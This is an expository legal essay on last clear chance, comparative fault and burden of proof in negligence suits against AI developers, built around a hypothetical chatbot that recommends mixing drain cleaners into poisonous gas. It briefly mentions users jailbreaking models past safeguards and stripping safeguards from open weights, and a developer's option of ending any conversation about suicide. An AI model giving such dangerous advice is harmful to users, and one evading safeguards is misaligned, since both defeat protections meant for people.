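# Last clear chance and the burden of proof when the AI developer holds the evidence

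## Fault, proof and who holds the records

Last clear chance is a rule in Anglo-American negligence law, which lets people recover money for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. Under the rule, a claimant who was also careless can still recover if the defendant had the final opportunity to avoid the harm and carelessly missed it. The rule could be used against AI companies, because a company that runs an AI model can usually cut off a user or disable a feature long after release. The company also keeps the records that would show whether it should have acted, so a dispute over who had the last chance quickly raises questions of proof.

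In the United States, general-purpose AI models face little regulation before release. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, will largely govern their risks for now. American courts have begun to hear the first large batch of tort suits over these models, including several from families who blame a chatbot for a suicide.

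Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to clear a blocked drain. The chatbot recommends two cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas when mixed, and he mixes them. He sues the developer, the company that trained the model and runs it. The developer argues that he could have prevented the accident because the bottles carried warnings and the chatbot displayed one too. The developer's servers hold the records that show whether the chatbot displayed a warning, whether a safety filter caught the exchange, and whether staff had already seen complaints about the same answer.

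### What the claimant must prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances, and the breach must have caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Newly Possible's *Torts notes*, written for a law course, list five elements because they divide causation into factual cause (whether the breach contributed to the harm) and scope of liability (whether the defendant should be liable for this particular result).

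The claimant bears the burden of proof on every element of negligence. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* notes that whether a duty exists is generally a question for the judge. California's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), therefore leaves out duty. It requires the claimant to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant was harmed, and that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The American Law Institute (2005), whose Restatements set out the common law for judges, also put the burden of proving factual cause on the claimant in a draft of its third Restatement of Torts, subject to an exception.

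The plaintiff and the developer each hold some of the evidence on these elements. In the drain case, the man can prove damage from his own hospital file. To prove breach, he might argue that the developer never tested the model's advice on household chemicals, that it found the fault and released the model anyway, or that it ignored weeks of complaints. Each of these arguments depends on documents inside the company. On causation, the man can testify to why he mixed the products, but only the developer's engineers can say with much confidence how a working filter would have affected the answer.

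### Production and persuasion

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for the court to consider it, and a party that fails to do so loses the point before a jury weighs the evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. O'Connor (2005) separated the two for the US Supreme Court in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a dispute about a disabled boy's schooling, and applied the default rule that the party seeking relief bears the burden of persuasion.

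Civil courts ordinarily ask whether a fact is more likely true than not, so the burden of persuasion changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the jury in the drain case has heard everything. Whoever bears the burden, the man wins this point if the jury puts the probability that the developer was careless at 70 per cent, and loses it at 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, he loses if the burden is his and wins if it is the developer's.

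Missing evidence has the same effect. If the developer deleted the relevant log in the ordinary course of business, and nothing else shows what its staff knew, the jury has no basis for a figure. The party with the burden of proof then loses, often because it can't meet its burden of production.

In *Schaffer*, the burden of proof changed the ruling. The administrative judge who first heard the case thought the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the school district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district, and the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in balance and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents, and O'Connor remarked that very few cases are so evenly balanced. That is probably right when both sides can see the evidence. The parents in *Schaffer* could, because a statute entitled them to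 inspect the school's records on their child. When one side holds the records and the other cannot get them, gaps in the evidence will be more common, and the burden will decide more cases.

Legislators and agencies have sometimes wanted claimants to win when the evidence is evenly balanced. The US Department of Labor once applied such a rule, known as the "true doubt" rule, to injured workers' benefits claims. The US Supreme Court struck it down in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) as contrary to the federal statute on agency hearings.

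The burden of production applies earlier than the burden of persuasion and, in disputes about AI, perhaps more often. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviewed litigation over AI and other automated systems and found that many cases end before trial. Claimants must make a preliminary showing to obtain the other side's records, and cases often stall when claimants cannot do so. Shifting only the burden of persuasion would come too late to help those claimants.

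### The user's own carelessness

Contributory negligence is the claimant's own carelessness. Under the traditional rule, it defeats the whole claim, however small the claimant's share of the blame. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still apply this rule, as the District of Columbia largely does. Almost everywhere else in the United States, courts apply comparative fault, dividing the loss according to each party's share of fault. In the pure form, which California adopted in 1975, a claimant who was 90 per cent to blame still recovers a tenth of the loss. The modified forms bar recovery when the claimant's share passes 50 per cent in some states, and when it reaches 50 per cent in others.

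| Claimant's share of fault | Contributory negligence | Pure comparative fault | Modified: nothing above 50% | Modified: nothing at 50% or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $0 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |

Small differences in the evidence can therefore change the award greatly. If a log shows that the chatbot displayed a clear warning and the man dismissed it, the jury might raise his share of the fault from 40 per cent to 60. That would cost him $20,000 in a pure state, while in a modified state he would recover nothing.

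In most American courts the claimant's carelessness is an affirmative defence, so the defendant must plead and prove it, and the claimant does not have to show that he was careful. According to the textbook chapter *Affirmative Defenses to Negligence*, the defendant must prove each element of the defence as more likely than not, and a complete defence then blocks recovery even if the claimant has proved his own case to a certainty. Comparative fault is usually only a partial defence, but the defendant still bears the burden of proving it. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), the defendant must prove both that the claimant was negligent and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. The judge should not put the question to the jury without substantial evidence of the claimant's negligence, so the defendant in effect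 also bears a burden of production.

The rule is similar for strict product liability, which holds a maker liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. A California defendant who blames the claimant for misusing or modifying the product must prove it, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024).

So a developer that blames the user already carries the burden of proof on that point in most of the country. Proposals to move the burden would mainly affect breach and causation. But a developer can also use the same facts to deny causation. If it argues that the man had the bottles in his hands and would have mixed them whatever the chatbot wrote, it is disputing factual cause, which the man must prove to the jury. Who carries the burden can therefore depend on whether the court treats the argument as blaming the user or as denying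 causation.

### Who is suing

If the man survives and sues, his conduct counts as contributory negligence or comparative fault, and the developer must prove it. Courts do limit this defence. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (1972), a minor working a power press put his hand under the ram. The New Jersey court refused to let the manufacturer rely on the minor's carelessness, because the press lacked a safety device meant to guard against that very mistake. A user could make the same argument about a missing filter.

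In a suit over medical treatment, California courts also disregard the patient's carelessness before the treatment. The Judicial Council of California cites a wider principle that when a defendant performs a service negligently, the jury ignores the conduct that created the condition the service was meant to remedy. Someone who turned to a chatbot in a medical or emotional crisis might invoke that principle, but a court would first have to accept that the chatbot was providing the kind of service it covers.

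If the man dies and his family sues, his fault usually counts against them, even though they did nothing careless themselves. The Illinois Courts' *B31.08.01 Damages*, a model instruction for deaths that leave a sole beneficiary, directs the jury to find for the defendant if the dead person bore more than 50 per cent of the responsibility, and otherwise to reduce the damages. In Florida the jury assesses the full loss and the judge makes the reduction. The form in Justia's *502.5 Comparative Negligence, Non-Party Fault and Multiple Defendants* covers the negligence of the dead person, of a survivor or of anyone else. Here too, the defendant ordinarily bears the burden of proving fault. But the only person who could explain what he read, and why he went ahead, is dead. The developer's record may then be the fullest account of his last conversation, and the family needs it both to prove breach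 and to answer the claim that he was at fault.

Suppose the gas drifts upstairs and injures a neighbour. She never used the chatbot and did nothing careless that could count against her claim. The developer can still blame the user in two ways.

The developer can argue that the man's conduct was a superseding cause, a later act by someone else that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the defendant to prove all four elements of this defence: that the other person's conduct came after its own; that a reasonable person would consider that conduct a highly unusual response to the situation; that the defendant did not know and had no reason to expect it; and that the harm differed in kind from what one could have expected from the defendant's conduct. The developer would struggle here, because a man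 following the chatbot's instructions is hardly extraordinary.

Deliberate misuse gives the developer a better argument. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) covers intentional and criminal acts, and again the defendant must prove its case. But California law recognises duties to protect against foreseeable criminal acts, so a crime does not automatically release the defendant. A developer would struggle to call misuse unforeseeable if its own staff had flagged the same misuse a month earlier, and the record of that flag would be in the developer's logs.

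The developer can also ask to divide the loss with the user, even though nobody has sued the user. In *Hedding Kelton v. Madrigal* (2023), a California appeal, the defendants sought an instruction that would let the jury assign a percentage of fault to a man named Minh Do. The instruction required them to prove that he was at fault and that his fault was a substantial factor in the harm, and all the percentages had to total 100. States differ on who bears the user's share if he cannot pay. In some, the neighbour can collect it from the developer. In others she cannot, so any fault the developer shifts to the user reduces the amount she receives.

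### Logs and what the user can see

A developer's logs are its records of conversations, model actions, safety flags, staff reviews and account decisions. Companies differ in what they record and how long they keep it. In the drain case, a full set would include the timestamped exchange, the model version, and any standing instructions that shaped the answer. It would also include the result of each automated safety check, any note by a human reviewer, and earlier warnings or suspensions on the account. When the model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer, the log of its actions may be the only detailed account of what it did.

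Users see much less. The large consumer chat services let them reread and download past conversations, so the man can retrieve his unless he has deleted them. The download usually doesn't include a reviewer's notes or complaints from other users who received the same answer. His family may not have the password to his account. The neighbour has no account and no conversation to retrieve, so she starts with no records.

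Logs are also only part of what a claimant needs. Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies have and their opponents tend to lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A log might show that a filter scored the man's question as harmless, but an expert would need access to the filter to say whether a competent filter would have caught it. Developers update and retire models, so by then the version that gave the answer may no longer be available to test. In the copyright litigation between *The New York Times* and OpenAI and Microsoft, the parties have fought over which output logs and model versions the companies had to keep. Developers can also cite trade secrecy and the privacy of other users as grounds to resist disclosure.

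When a business builds its own product on a developer's model, writes its own standing instructions and deals with the customers itself, each company holds some of the records. A claimant who sues only the business must seek the rest from the developer, and courts are slower to compel disclosure from a company that is not a party to the case.

### What a developer can still do after release

Most leading models are closed. Users reach them through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay with the developer. Ramakrishnan describes the control this gives the developer. It can monitor for suspicious requests using both automated and human review, check a user's age or profession before unlocking a capability, and retrain the model when it finds a flaw. It can restrict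 or suspend access for an individual or for a business that has built on the model, and it can direct a user in distress to mental health services. Because everything runs through its own systems, the developer can also withdraw a feature or a whole model.

These controls often fail. Users "jailbreak" models by wording requests to get past the safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Monitoring takes staff and money that smaller companies may lack. The power to suspend an account is little use to a developer that had no reason to look at it, so a developer that left a control unused was not necessarily careless. That depends on what it knew or should have known at the time, and most of the evidence is in the logs.

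A developer that posts a model's weights on the internet gives up both control over the model and logs of its use. Anyone can download, copy and alter the weights, and a person with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards. The developer cannot monitor what the copies do, correct a flaw it discovers later or recall the copies. If the man in the drain case had run such a model on his own computer, any record of the conversation would be on that computer, and the developer's last opportunity to prevent the accident would have been the decision to publish the weights.

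## How the last-clear-chance rule works and where it survives

English judges had ruled that a careless claimant recovers nothing, and last clear chance developed as an exception to that rule. Courts first applied the exception to accidents on roads and railways.

### The total bar and the first exception

The bar goes back to *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), a King's Bench case about a riding accident in Derby. The defendant, who was repairing his house, had put a pole across part of the road, leaving another way through. One August evening the claimant rode into the pole as fast as his horse could go, and fell. A witness testified that there was enough light to see the pole from a hundred yards, and that a slower rider might have avoided it. The jury found for the defendant, and the court refused a new trial. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, held that the claimant could win only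 if the obstruction was the defendant's fault and the claimant had taken ordinary care himself.

The pole could not move, so the rider had the last opportunity to avoid the accident, and one of the judges thought the accident was entirely his fault. But Lord Ellenborough's wording was broad enough to defeat any careless claimant, regardless of the order of events. By 1828 another chief justice was telling a jury that the claimants could not succeed if both sides had taken too little care.

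In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), in the Court of Exchequer, the claimant was careless first. He had tied his donkey's forefeet together and left it to graze on a public road about eight yards wide. The defendant's wagon came down a slight slope at what a witness called a "smartish pace", with the driver some way behind his three horses, and ran the donkey over. The trial judge told the jury to find for the claimant if the driver could have avoided the accident with ordinary care, even if it was illegal to leave the donkey there, and the jury awarded the claimant 40 shillings.

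The defendant's lawyer cited *Butterfield* and argued that when both sides are at fault, neither can sue. The judges disagreed, holding that a claimant's carelessness defeated his claim only if he could, with ordinary care, have avoided the consequences of the defendant's negligence. Otherwise, one judge reasoned, a driver could justify running over goods left on the road, or a man asleep on it. The jury had to find only that a careful driver would have avoided the donkey, not that this driver had seen it.

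The phrase "last opportunity" came later, and the High Court of Australia, in *Alford v. Magee* (1952), traced it to John Salmond, whose torts textbook first appeared in 1907. Under Salmond's rule, when two careless people cause an accident, the one who had the last opportunity to avoid it is alone liable, provided he knew or should have known of the danger. Americans call this rule last clear chance, and Canadians call it ultimate negligence.

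Judges disagreed about why the order of events should matter. Many held that the defendant's later carelessness was the "proximate", or legally relevant, cause of the harm. Salmond's textbook contains a good objection to this. If two careless drivers collide and one of them has a passenger, that driver's negligence defeats his own claim against the other driver but not the passenger's. His negligence contributed to the collision in the same way in both claims, so causation can't explain the difference.

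### A defendant that had disabled its own brakes

Salmond's rule was hard to apply when the defendant's carelessness came before the claimant's. In one British Columbia case, an electric railway car struck and killed Benjamin Sands at a level crossing. According to Casemine's *Ultimate Negligence Overriding Contributory Negligence*, a summary of the case, the jury found that Sands had carelessly failed to watch for traffic. But the company was running the car too fast and with a defective brake, and the driver could not stop in time.

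Strictly, the company did not have the last opportunity to avoid the accident, because it had neglected the brake before Sands failed to look, and once he was on the line the driver could do nothing effective. The Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from Canada, nonetheless held the company liable in *British Columbia Electric Railway Company, Limited v. Loach* (1915). It reasoned that a working brake would have given the driver the last opportunity, and that the company could not rely on its own neglect to show that he had none. A Canadian chief justice later used the term "disabling negligence" for carelessness that comes before the claimant's but still has effects after it.

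*Loach* potentially covers any defendant that failed to maintain its means of preventing harm, including an AI developer that never built adequate monitoring. Under *Loach*, however, the exception again threatened to eliminate the total bar. If the law treats defendants as having had every opportunity that proper care would have given them, most negligent defendants had a last opportunity, because proper care would usually have prevented the accident. The High Court of Australia made this objection in *Alford*, by which time lawyers had come to speak of a "constructive last opportunity".

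The same reasoning can be used against claimants. The trial judge in *Alford* gave the jury the example of a man who goes out in a car with bad brakes and so cannot stop. The judge told them that the man's negligence continues up to the moment of collision, so he cannot complain that only the other driver had a chance to avoid it. If both parties disabled themselves beforehand, the idea of a last opportunity does not determine who is liable. Salmond tried to fit *Loach* into his rule in the 1919 edition of his textbook, and admitted in the preface that the common-law approach to contributory negligence seemed to him "essentially unsound".

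### The retreat from strict timing

The House of Lords, then the highest British court, loosened the rule in a case about a collision at sea, *Admiralty (H.M.S. "Radstock") v. "Volute"* (1921). The *Volute* changed course without sounding the required signal, and the *Radstock*, a destroyer, then went full speed ahead when the danger was already apparent. The court held both ships at fault, although on a strict view of timing the *Radstock* had the last opportunity to avoid the collision and should have borne the whole loss.

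Lord Birkenhead, who gave the leading judgment, divided the cases into three groups. The Supreme Court of Canada quoted his analysis in *Stanley v. The National Fruit Company Limited* (1930):

- If the claimant's carelessness would have done no damage without a later and separate act of carelessness by the defendant, the claimant recovers in full.
- If the claimant's carelessness creates such an emergency that the defendant has no real time to think and takes the wrong measure, the defendant is not negligent and the claimant recovers nothing.
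- Between these extremes, the two acts may be so close together, and so "mixed up", that both count as causes.

He wanted courts to take a broad, common-sense view, as a jury would, of which group a case belonged to. If a court found both ships at fault, it divided the loss between them, but on land a claimant who shared the fault got nothing. By widening the middle group, the House of Lords therefore made the exception less useful to careless claimants in ordinary negligence suits.

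*Stanley* itself fell into the first group. Isaac Stanley had walked about 20 feet across a street in Saskatoon when he stopped to let traffic pass. Two cars passed without touching him, but a truck following six or eight feet behind the second car took the corner more widely and struck him where he stood. The driver testified that he first saw Stanley about six feet ahead, when it was too late to do anything. The majority held that even if Stanley had been careless in not watching for the truck, the driver's later negligence was the real cause. The driver had blocked his own view by following too closely, and Justice Lamont compared him to a man who lets someone blindfold him before he turns a corner.

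A claimant could sometimes win even if she had the last opportunity to avoid the accident. In a 1904 case before the High Court of Australia, a woman had walked across a railway line behind one train and into the path of another, whose driver had failed to sound his whistle. She could still have stopped after it was too late for him to brake, but the court allowed the jury to find for her on the ground that a whistle would have made her stop in time.

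Jurors and trial judges found the rule confusing. In *Symons v. Stacey* (1922), a woman was injured when a motor car hit the cart her husband was driving. The judge told the jury that the law was "most unsatisfactory" and that they should apportion the blame as best they could. The jury found both sides equally negligent, and the judge gave judgment for the motorist. The High Court of Australia ordered a new trial because, even assuming that the husband's carelessness counted against her, the jury should have been told to decide whether he could have avoided the consequences of the motorist's negligence by taking reasonable care.

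By the time of *Alford*, the same court had concluded that no rule of law could properly be stated in terms of last opportunity. Leslie Alford died after his motorcycle collided with a car near a Melbourne junction. Everything that mattered happened within two or three seconds, so the court saw no basis for saying that the motorist had a chance to avoid the collision that Alford lacked. If both men were careless, his widow's claim had to fail.

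The court kept the exception for other cases, but based it on fairness. In some accidents the parties' positions differ so much that it would be unreasonable to hold the claimant responsible for his own harm. The defendant might have had a real opportunity to avoid the harm when the claimant had none, or have been careless well after the claimant was. The defendant might also have been "master of the situation" and chosen to run a risk, or had such an advantage over the claimant that it ought to have been master of the situation, and unreasonably failed to use that advantage. This explains the donkey and railway cases much better than Salmond's formula does, but gives a jury less guidance.

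### Helpless and inattentive claimants

American courts kept a more definite rule. The American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts sets it out in two sections, which differ in what they require the defendant to have known.

Section 479 covers the helpless claimant, who has carelessly got into danger and, immediately before the harm, can no longer escape by taking reasonable care. For example, a man whose foot is stuck in a railway track can recover if the train driver knew of his situation and had reason to realise the danger. He can also recover if the driver did not know but would have found out by keeping the lookout he owed the man.

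Section 480 covers the inattentive claimant, who could still escape if he paid attention, such as someone walking along the track while listening to music. He can recover only if the driver actually knew he was there and realised, or had reason to realise, that he was not paying attention and so was unlikely to notice the train in time.

| | Helpless claimant (section 479) | Inattentive claimant (section 480) |
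|---|---|---|
| Could the claimant still have avoided the harm? | No | Yes, by paying attention |
| Defendant knew of the claimant's situation and had reason to realise the danger | Claimant recovers | Claimant recovers if the defendant also had reason to realise he was inattentive |
| Defendant did not know, but should have | Claimant recovers | Claimant recovers nothing |

The table assumes that the defendant still had time to prevent the harm and carelessly failed to do so.

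The stricter requirement is sensible because an inattentive walker can save himself until the last moment. If the driver isn't looking either, neither is better placed to prevent the accident. Once the driver has seen the walker and noticed that he is oblivious, the driver is better placed. But the requirement also means that a driver who never looked can be better off legally than one who looked and reacted too slowly.

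Both sections also require the defendant to have carelessly failed to use its "then existing opportunity" to avoid the harm. A railway with defective brakes has no such opportunity by the time its driver sees someone on the line. The wording therefore seems to exclude the *Loach* argument, and most American courts declined to follow *Loach* on this point. This is a serious limit for claimants whose main complaint is that the defendant never equipped itself to prevent the harm. They can still use that failure to prove the defendant was negligent, but not to overcome their own carelessness.

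### Who proves what

North Carolina still applies both the total bar and last clear chance, so the burden of proof moves between the parties during a trial there. As in most states, the claimant must prove negligence and the defendant must prove contributory negligence, the latter under section 1-139 of the state's General Statutes. If the defendant does so, the claimant can still win by proving last clear chance.

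To do so, the claimant must show that:

1. the claimant's own negligence had put him in a danger he could not escape;
2. the defendant knew this, or should have discovered it by taking reasonable care;
3. the defendant had the time and the means to avoid the harm;
4. the defendant negligently failed to use them; and
5. the claimant suffered the harm as a result.

Suppose a claimant has lost $100,000 and the jury finds that both parties were negligent, but the evidence on whether the defendant still had time to act is evenly balanced. In North Carolina, the claimant has failed to prove the third element and receives nothing.

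Under *Alford*, the defence would instead fail on the same evenly balanced evidence, and the claimant would receive the full $100,000. One of the lower-court judges had put the burden of proving a last opportunity on the claimant, but the High Court of Australia disagreed. In its view, a defendant who relies on contributory negligence must prove that the claimant was careless in a way that amounts to a defence, and carelessness within the last-opportunity exception does not.

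Either allocation of the burden of proof is coherent. North Carolina treats last clear chance as a separate answer to a defence that has already been established, so the party raising it must prove it. The court in *Alford* treated it as a limit on the defence itself. The idea of a last opportunity does not determine which approach is right, so the choice has to rest on something else, such as which party is better placed to produce the evidence.

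North Carolina's allocation of the burden of proof is hard on claimants under that test. Apart from the claimant's own danger and the harm itself, everything the claimant must prove concerns the defendant: what it knew or should have found out, when, and what it could have done. The claimant therefore bears the burden of proving last clear chance without having the defendant's records.

This mattered less in road accidents, where outsiders could often reconstruct events. In *Stanley*, the Supreme Court of Canada had a policeman's measurement of the skid marks, tests of how quickly the truck could stop, and two witnesses to what the driver said afterwards. *Alford* was more difficult because the motorist was the only living eyewitness. The widow's lawyers opened their case by introducing two statements he had made, one to the police and one at the inquest. Without those official inquiries,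 she would have had very little evidence to present before the motorist chose to testify.

When the defendant is a company and the dispute is about what its staff knew, there may be no outside evidence, and a claimant suing an AI developer would need the logs. A helpless claimant is somewhat better off than an inattentive one because he can rely on what a reasonable lookout would have revealed, which an expert may be able to reconstruct. An inattentive claimant under section 480 has to prove the defendant's actual knowledge, which usually means finding a document or a witness inside the company.

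Legislators had already shifted the burden of proof for some accidents. Stanley sued under a 1924 Saskatchewan statute that required the owner or driver of a motor vehicle to prove that an injury on the highway had not arisen from the driver's negligence or improper conduct. The provincial appeal court thought the fruit company had proved this, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a driver whose view of the street was blocked had a duty to go slowly enough to stop within the distance he could see, and that the company's driver had breached it. The statute shifted the burden of proof on the driver's negligence regardless of which party had the last opportunity to avoid the accident.

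### Why most places dropped the rule

Last clear chance softened the total bar but was just as crude, because a careless claimant recovered either everything or nothing, depending on whether the exception applied. Admiralty courts already divided the loss when both ships were at fault. An international convention of 1910 provided for dividing it according to blame, and Britain adopted that approach for collisions at sea in 1911. Salmond came to think it the only satisfactory rule.

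Britain extended the apportionment of damages to accidents on land with the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945. Under section 1(1), a claimant's fault no longer defeats the claim. Instead, the court reduces the damages by the amount it thinks "just and equitable" given the claimant's share in the responsibility. Section 1(1) does not mention the last-opportunity rule, but it removed the rule's main purpose. In 1949 Lord Justice Denning described the rule as fallacious and dead. The Australian state of Victoria passed an almost identical statute in 1951, but it did not apply to earlier accidents and so could not help Alford's widow.

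In California, the courts made the change. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), a driver tried to cross three lanes of oncoming traffic to reach a service station, and a taxi that had sped through a yellow light hit her. Both drivers had been negligent, so under existing law she would have recovered nothing. A section of the state's Civil Code seemed to codify that rule, but the California Supreme Court held that the legislature had meant to state the common law of the time, not to stop its development. The court replaced the total bar on recovery with comparative fault.

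The court abolished last clear chance along with the bar. A rule that had spared some claimants from losing everything would now give them a windfall. Suppose a claimant with a loss of $100,000 is 40 per cent to blame, and the defendant had the last clear chance:

| Rule | Claimant receives |
|---|---|
| Total bar, no exception | $0 |
| Total bar with last clear chance | $100,000 |
| Comparative fault | $60,000 |
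| Comparative fault with last clear chance kept as a separate rule | $100,000 |

Most American states took the same view as they adopted comparative fault. The American Law Institute followed in 2000 with the volume of its third Restatement on apportionment of liability. Section 3 abolishes the special doctrines, including last clear chance, that courts had developed to protect claimants from the total bar. It also applies the same standard to a claimant's carelessness as to a defendant's.

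The argument is strongest against last clear chance as a rule that awards the claimant full damages. It does not settle how much weight a court should give to whether one party saw the danger and could have stopped it.

### Where the rule survives

Four states and the District of Columbia still generally bar claimants whose own negligence contributed to their injury from recovering anything. All five make an exception for last clear chance, but they differ in what the claimant must show to use it.

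| Jurisdiction | Position on the total bar | What last clear chance requires |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Applies | The defendant actually knew of the claimant's danger |
| Maryland | Applies; the state's highest court declined to abolish it in 2013 | Something new gave the defendant a fresh opportunity to prevent the harm |
| North Carolina | Applies | The defendant knew, or should have discovered, that the claimant was in danger and could not escape |
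| Virginia | Applies | Should have seen is enough for a helpless claimant; an inattentive one must show that the defendant saw him |
| District of Columbia | Applies, except to pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users hit by motor vehicles | The defendant knew, or should have known, of the danger and of the claimant's inability to escape it or failure to notice it |

The Maryland decision *Coleman v. Soccer Association of Columbia* shows how severe the contributory negligence bar can be. A volunteer football coach swung on the crossbar of an unsecured goal, which fell and crushed part of his face. The jury found both him and the association negligent, so he recovered nothing. The majority accepted that most states had abandoned the bar but thought the legislature should decide whether Maryland would, since it had repeatedly considered bills to do so and passed none.

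Maryland also limits last clear chance by requiring a fresh opportunity. The claimant must prove that a later event gave the defendant another chance to act, not only that the defendant was careless from the start and remained so.

The District of Columbia's exception, which dates from 2016, lets a pedestrian or cyclist hit by a motor vehicle recover unless his own negligence was greater than that of all the defendants combined. The statute expressly leaves last clear chance in place. Elsewhere the bar survives in particular kinds of claim. Indiana, for example, still applies it to medical malpractice and to tort suits against government bodies.

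### The last opportunity as a share of fault

In the other states, a claimant can still use the defendant's last opportunity to avoid the harm to argue that the defendant should bear a larger share of the blame. Under section 8 of the third Restatement, juries should consider each party's awareness of the risk or indifference to it, and how strongly its conduct was connected to the harm. A defendant that saw the danger, had time to act and did nothing will often look worse on both points than a claimant who was briefly inattentive.

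But a claimant's earlier fault now counts even if the defendant had the last opportunity to avoid the accident. In the English case of *Froom v. Butcher* (1975), a driver caused a collision that injured another motorist, who had chosen not to wear a seat belt. The driver had the last opportunity to avoid the crash, but the Court of Appeal still cut the motorist's damages by 20 per cent because not wearing a belt had contributed to his injuries, though not to the collision.

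American juries rarely explain how they divide fault, so it is hard to know how much a defendant's missed opportunity to prevent the harm changes the percentages. In a state with a modified comparative-fault rule, proof that the defendant ignored a warning could lower the claimant's share of the fault from 55 per cent to 45, which would raise the award on a $100,000 loss from nothing to $55,000.

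Under comparative fault, a claimant also does not have to prove last clear chance in reply to the defence, as he would in North Carolina, so there is one less stage at which he can lose. But he still needs evidence of what the defendant knew to persuade the jury that the defendant knew of the danger and could have stopped it.

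## The case for the ordinary burdens of proof

The simplest response to these evidence problems is to keep requiring the claimant to prove negligence and causation, and the developer to prove the user's fault. A claimant who needed the developer's records would seek them in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, backed by a judge's order if necessary.

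Supporters of this position need to believe only that moving the burden would cause worse mistakes than it corrected, not that developers are usually careful.

### Wrongly holding developers liable

Suppose 100 people sue a developer, and the evidence doesn't show in any of their cases whether the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If carelessness caused the harm in 30 cases, the ordinary rule leaves 30 people without the compensation they deserve. Shifting the burden to the developer would make it pay all 100, including 70 people its carelessness did not harm. The two rules lead to the same number of mistakes if carelessness caused the harm in 50 cases, and the ordinary rule leads to more if the number is higher.

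In suits over chatbots, there is some reason to expect a low number, because so many people use chatbots that many will be doing so when something terrible happens to them for other reasons. The claimants' lawyers cited OpenAI's August 2025 figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in a filing attached to *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court order grouping several suits against the company. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be more than a million people a week. Some of them would have come to harm whatever the chatbot wrote, and a court that presumed causation from a distressing transcript would hold the developer liable in those cases too.

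But nobody knows the real proportion, and the argument mainly concerns causation. The number of users gives a court little reason to make claimants prove which safety tests a company ran or what its staff knew, since the company can usually establish those facts from its own files.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability for general-purpose models, partly because it better accounts for benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a chatbot's medical answers produce $10 million of benefits a year, with $1 million going to the developer and $9 million to users and their families. Even with reasonable care, the answers cause $3 million of harm a year. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm, lose $2 million a year and probably withdraw the feature, although it does much more good than harm.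 Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing, so it can keep offering the feature.

Moving the burden of proof brings negligence closer to strict liability, because a careful developer that cannot prove its care pays as if it had been careless. How much closer depends on how often careful developers would lack that proof. A large company with good records should usually be able to prove what precautions it took. It would have more trouble disproving causation, because its records cannot show what a user would have done if the chatbot had answered differently. The argument from uncaptured benefits is therefore a stronger reason to keep the burden on the claimant for causation than for breach. Ramakrishnan himself would relax the claimant's burden on breach when a model malfunctions seriously.

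Courts already consider how liability would affect a useful service. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to professional care, partly because such a duty might discourage counselling and deter people from seeking help. A developer could argue that if it had to disprove negligence after every suicide, it would be safest to end any conversation that mentioned the subject, even when talking would help. The comparison is imperfect because a pastor does not design a product for hundreds of millions of people.

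Law professor Robin Feldman expects courts in product cases to weigh an alleged defect against what a fix would do to the product, according to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*. That approach lets a judge or jury consider the product's benefits without first deciding every doubtful case for the developer.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, is more worried about tort law as a whole. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he points out that Covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media all developed under legal limits on liability, and he fears that extensive liability could halt the growth of American software. He would like developers and their customers to divide foreseeable losses by contract. One reader objected that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer, and that leaving the loss with the bystander is also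 a policy choice.

Ball's essay only partly supports the ordinary rules. He thinks the riskiest course for developers is simply to defend their present freedom from most liability. As one compromise, he suggests a negligence standard that protects companies following the industry's best practices. A developer that kept evidence of its compliance could meet such a standard whoever bore the burden of proof.

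### What users know and what developers can foresee

A user knows his own age, health and purpose, while the developer knows only what he types and what his account shows. In the drain case, the man could read the bottles and open a window, but the developer could do neither. People also use general-purpose models for so many tasks that no company could test them all. Negligence law allows for this by holding defendants responsible only for risks that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

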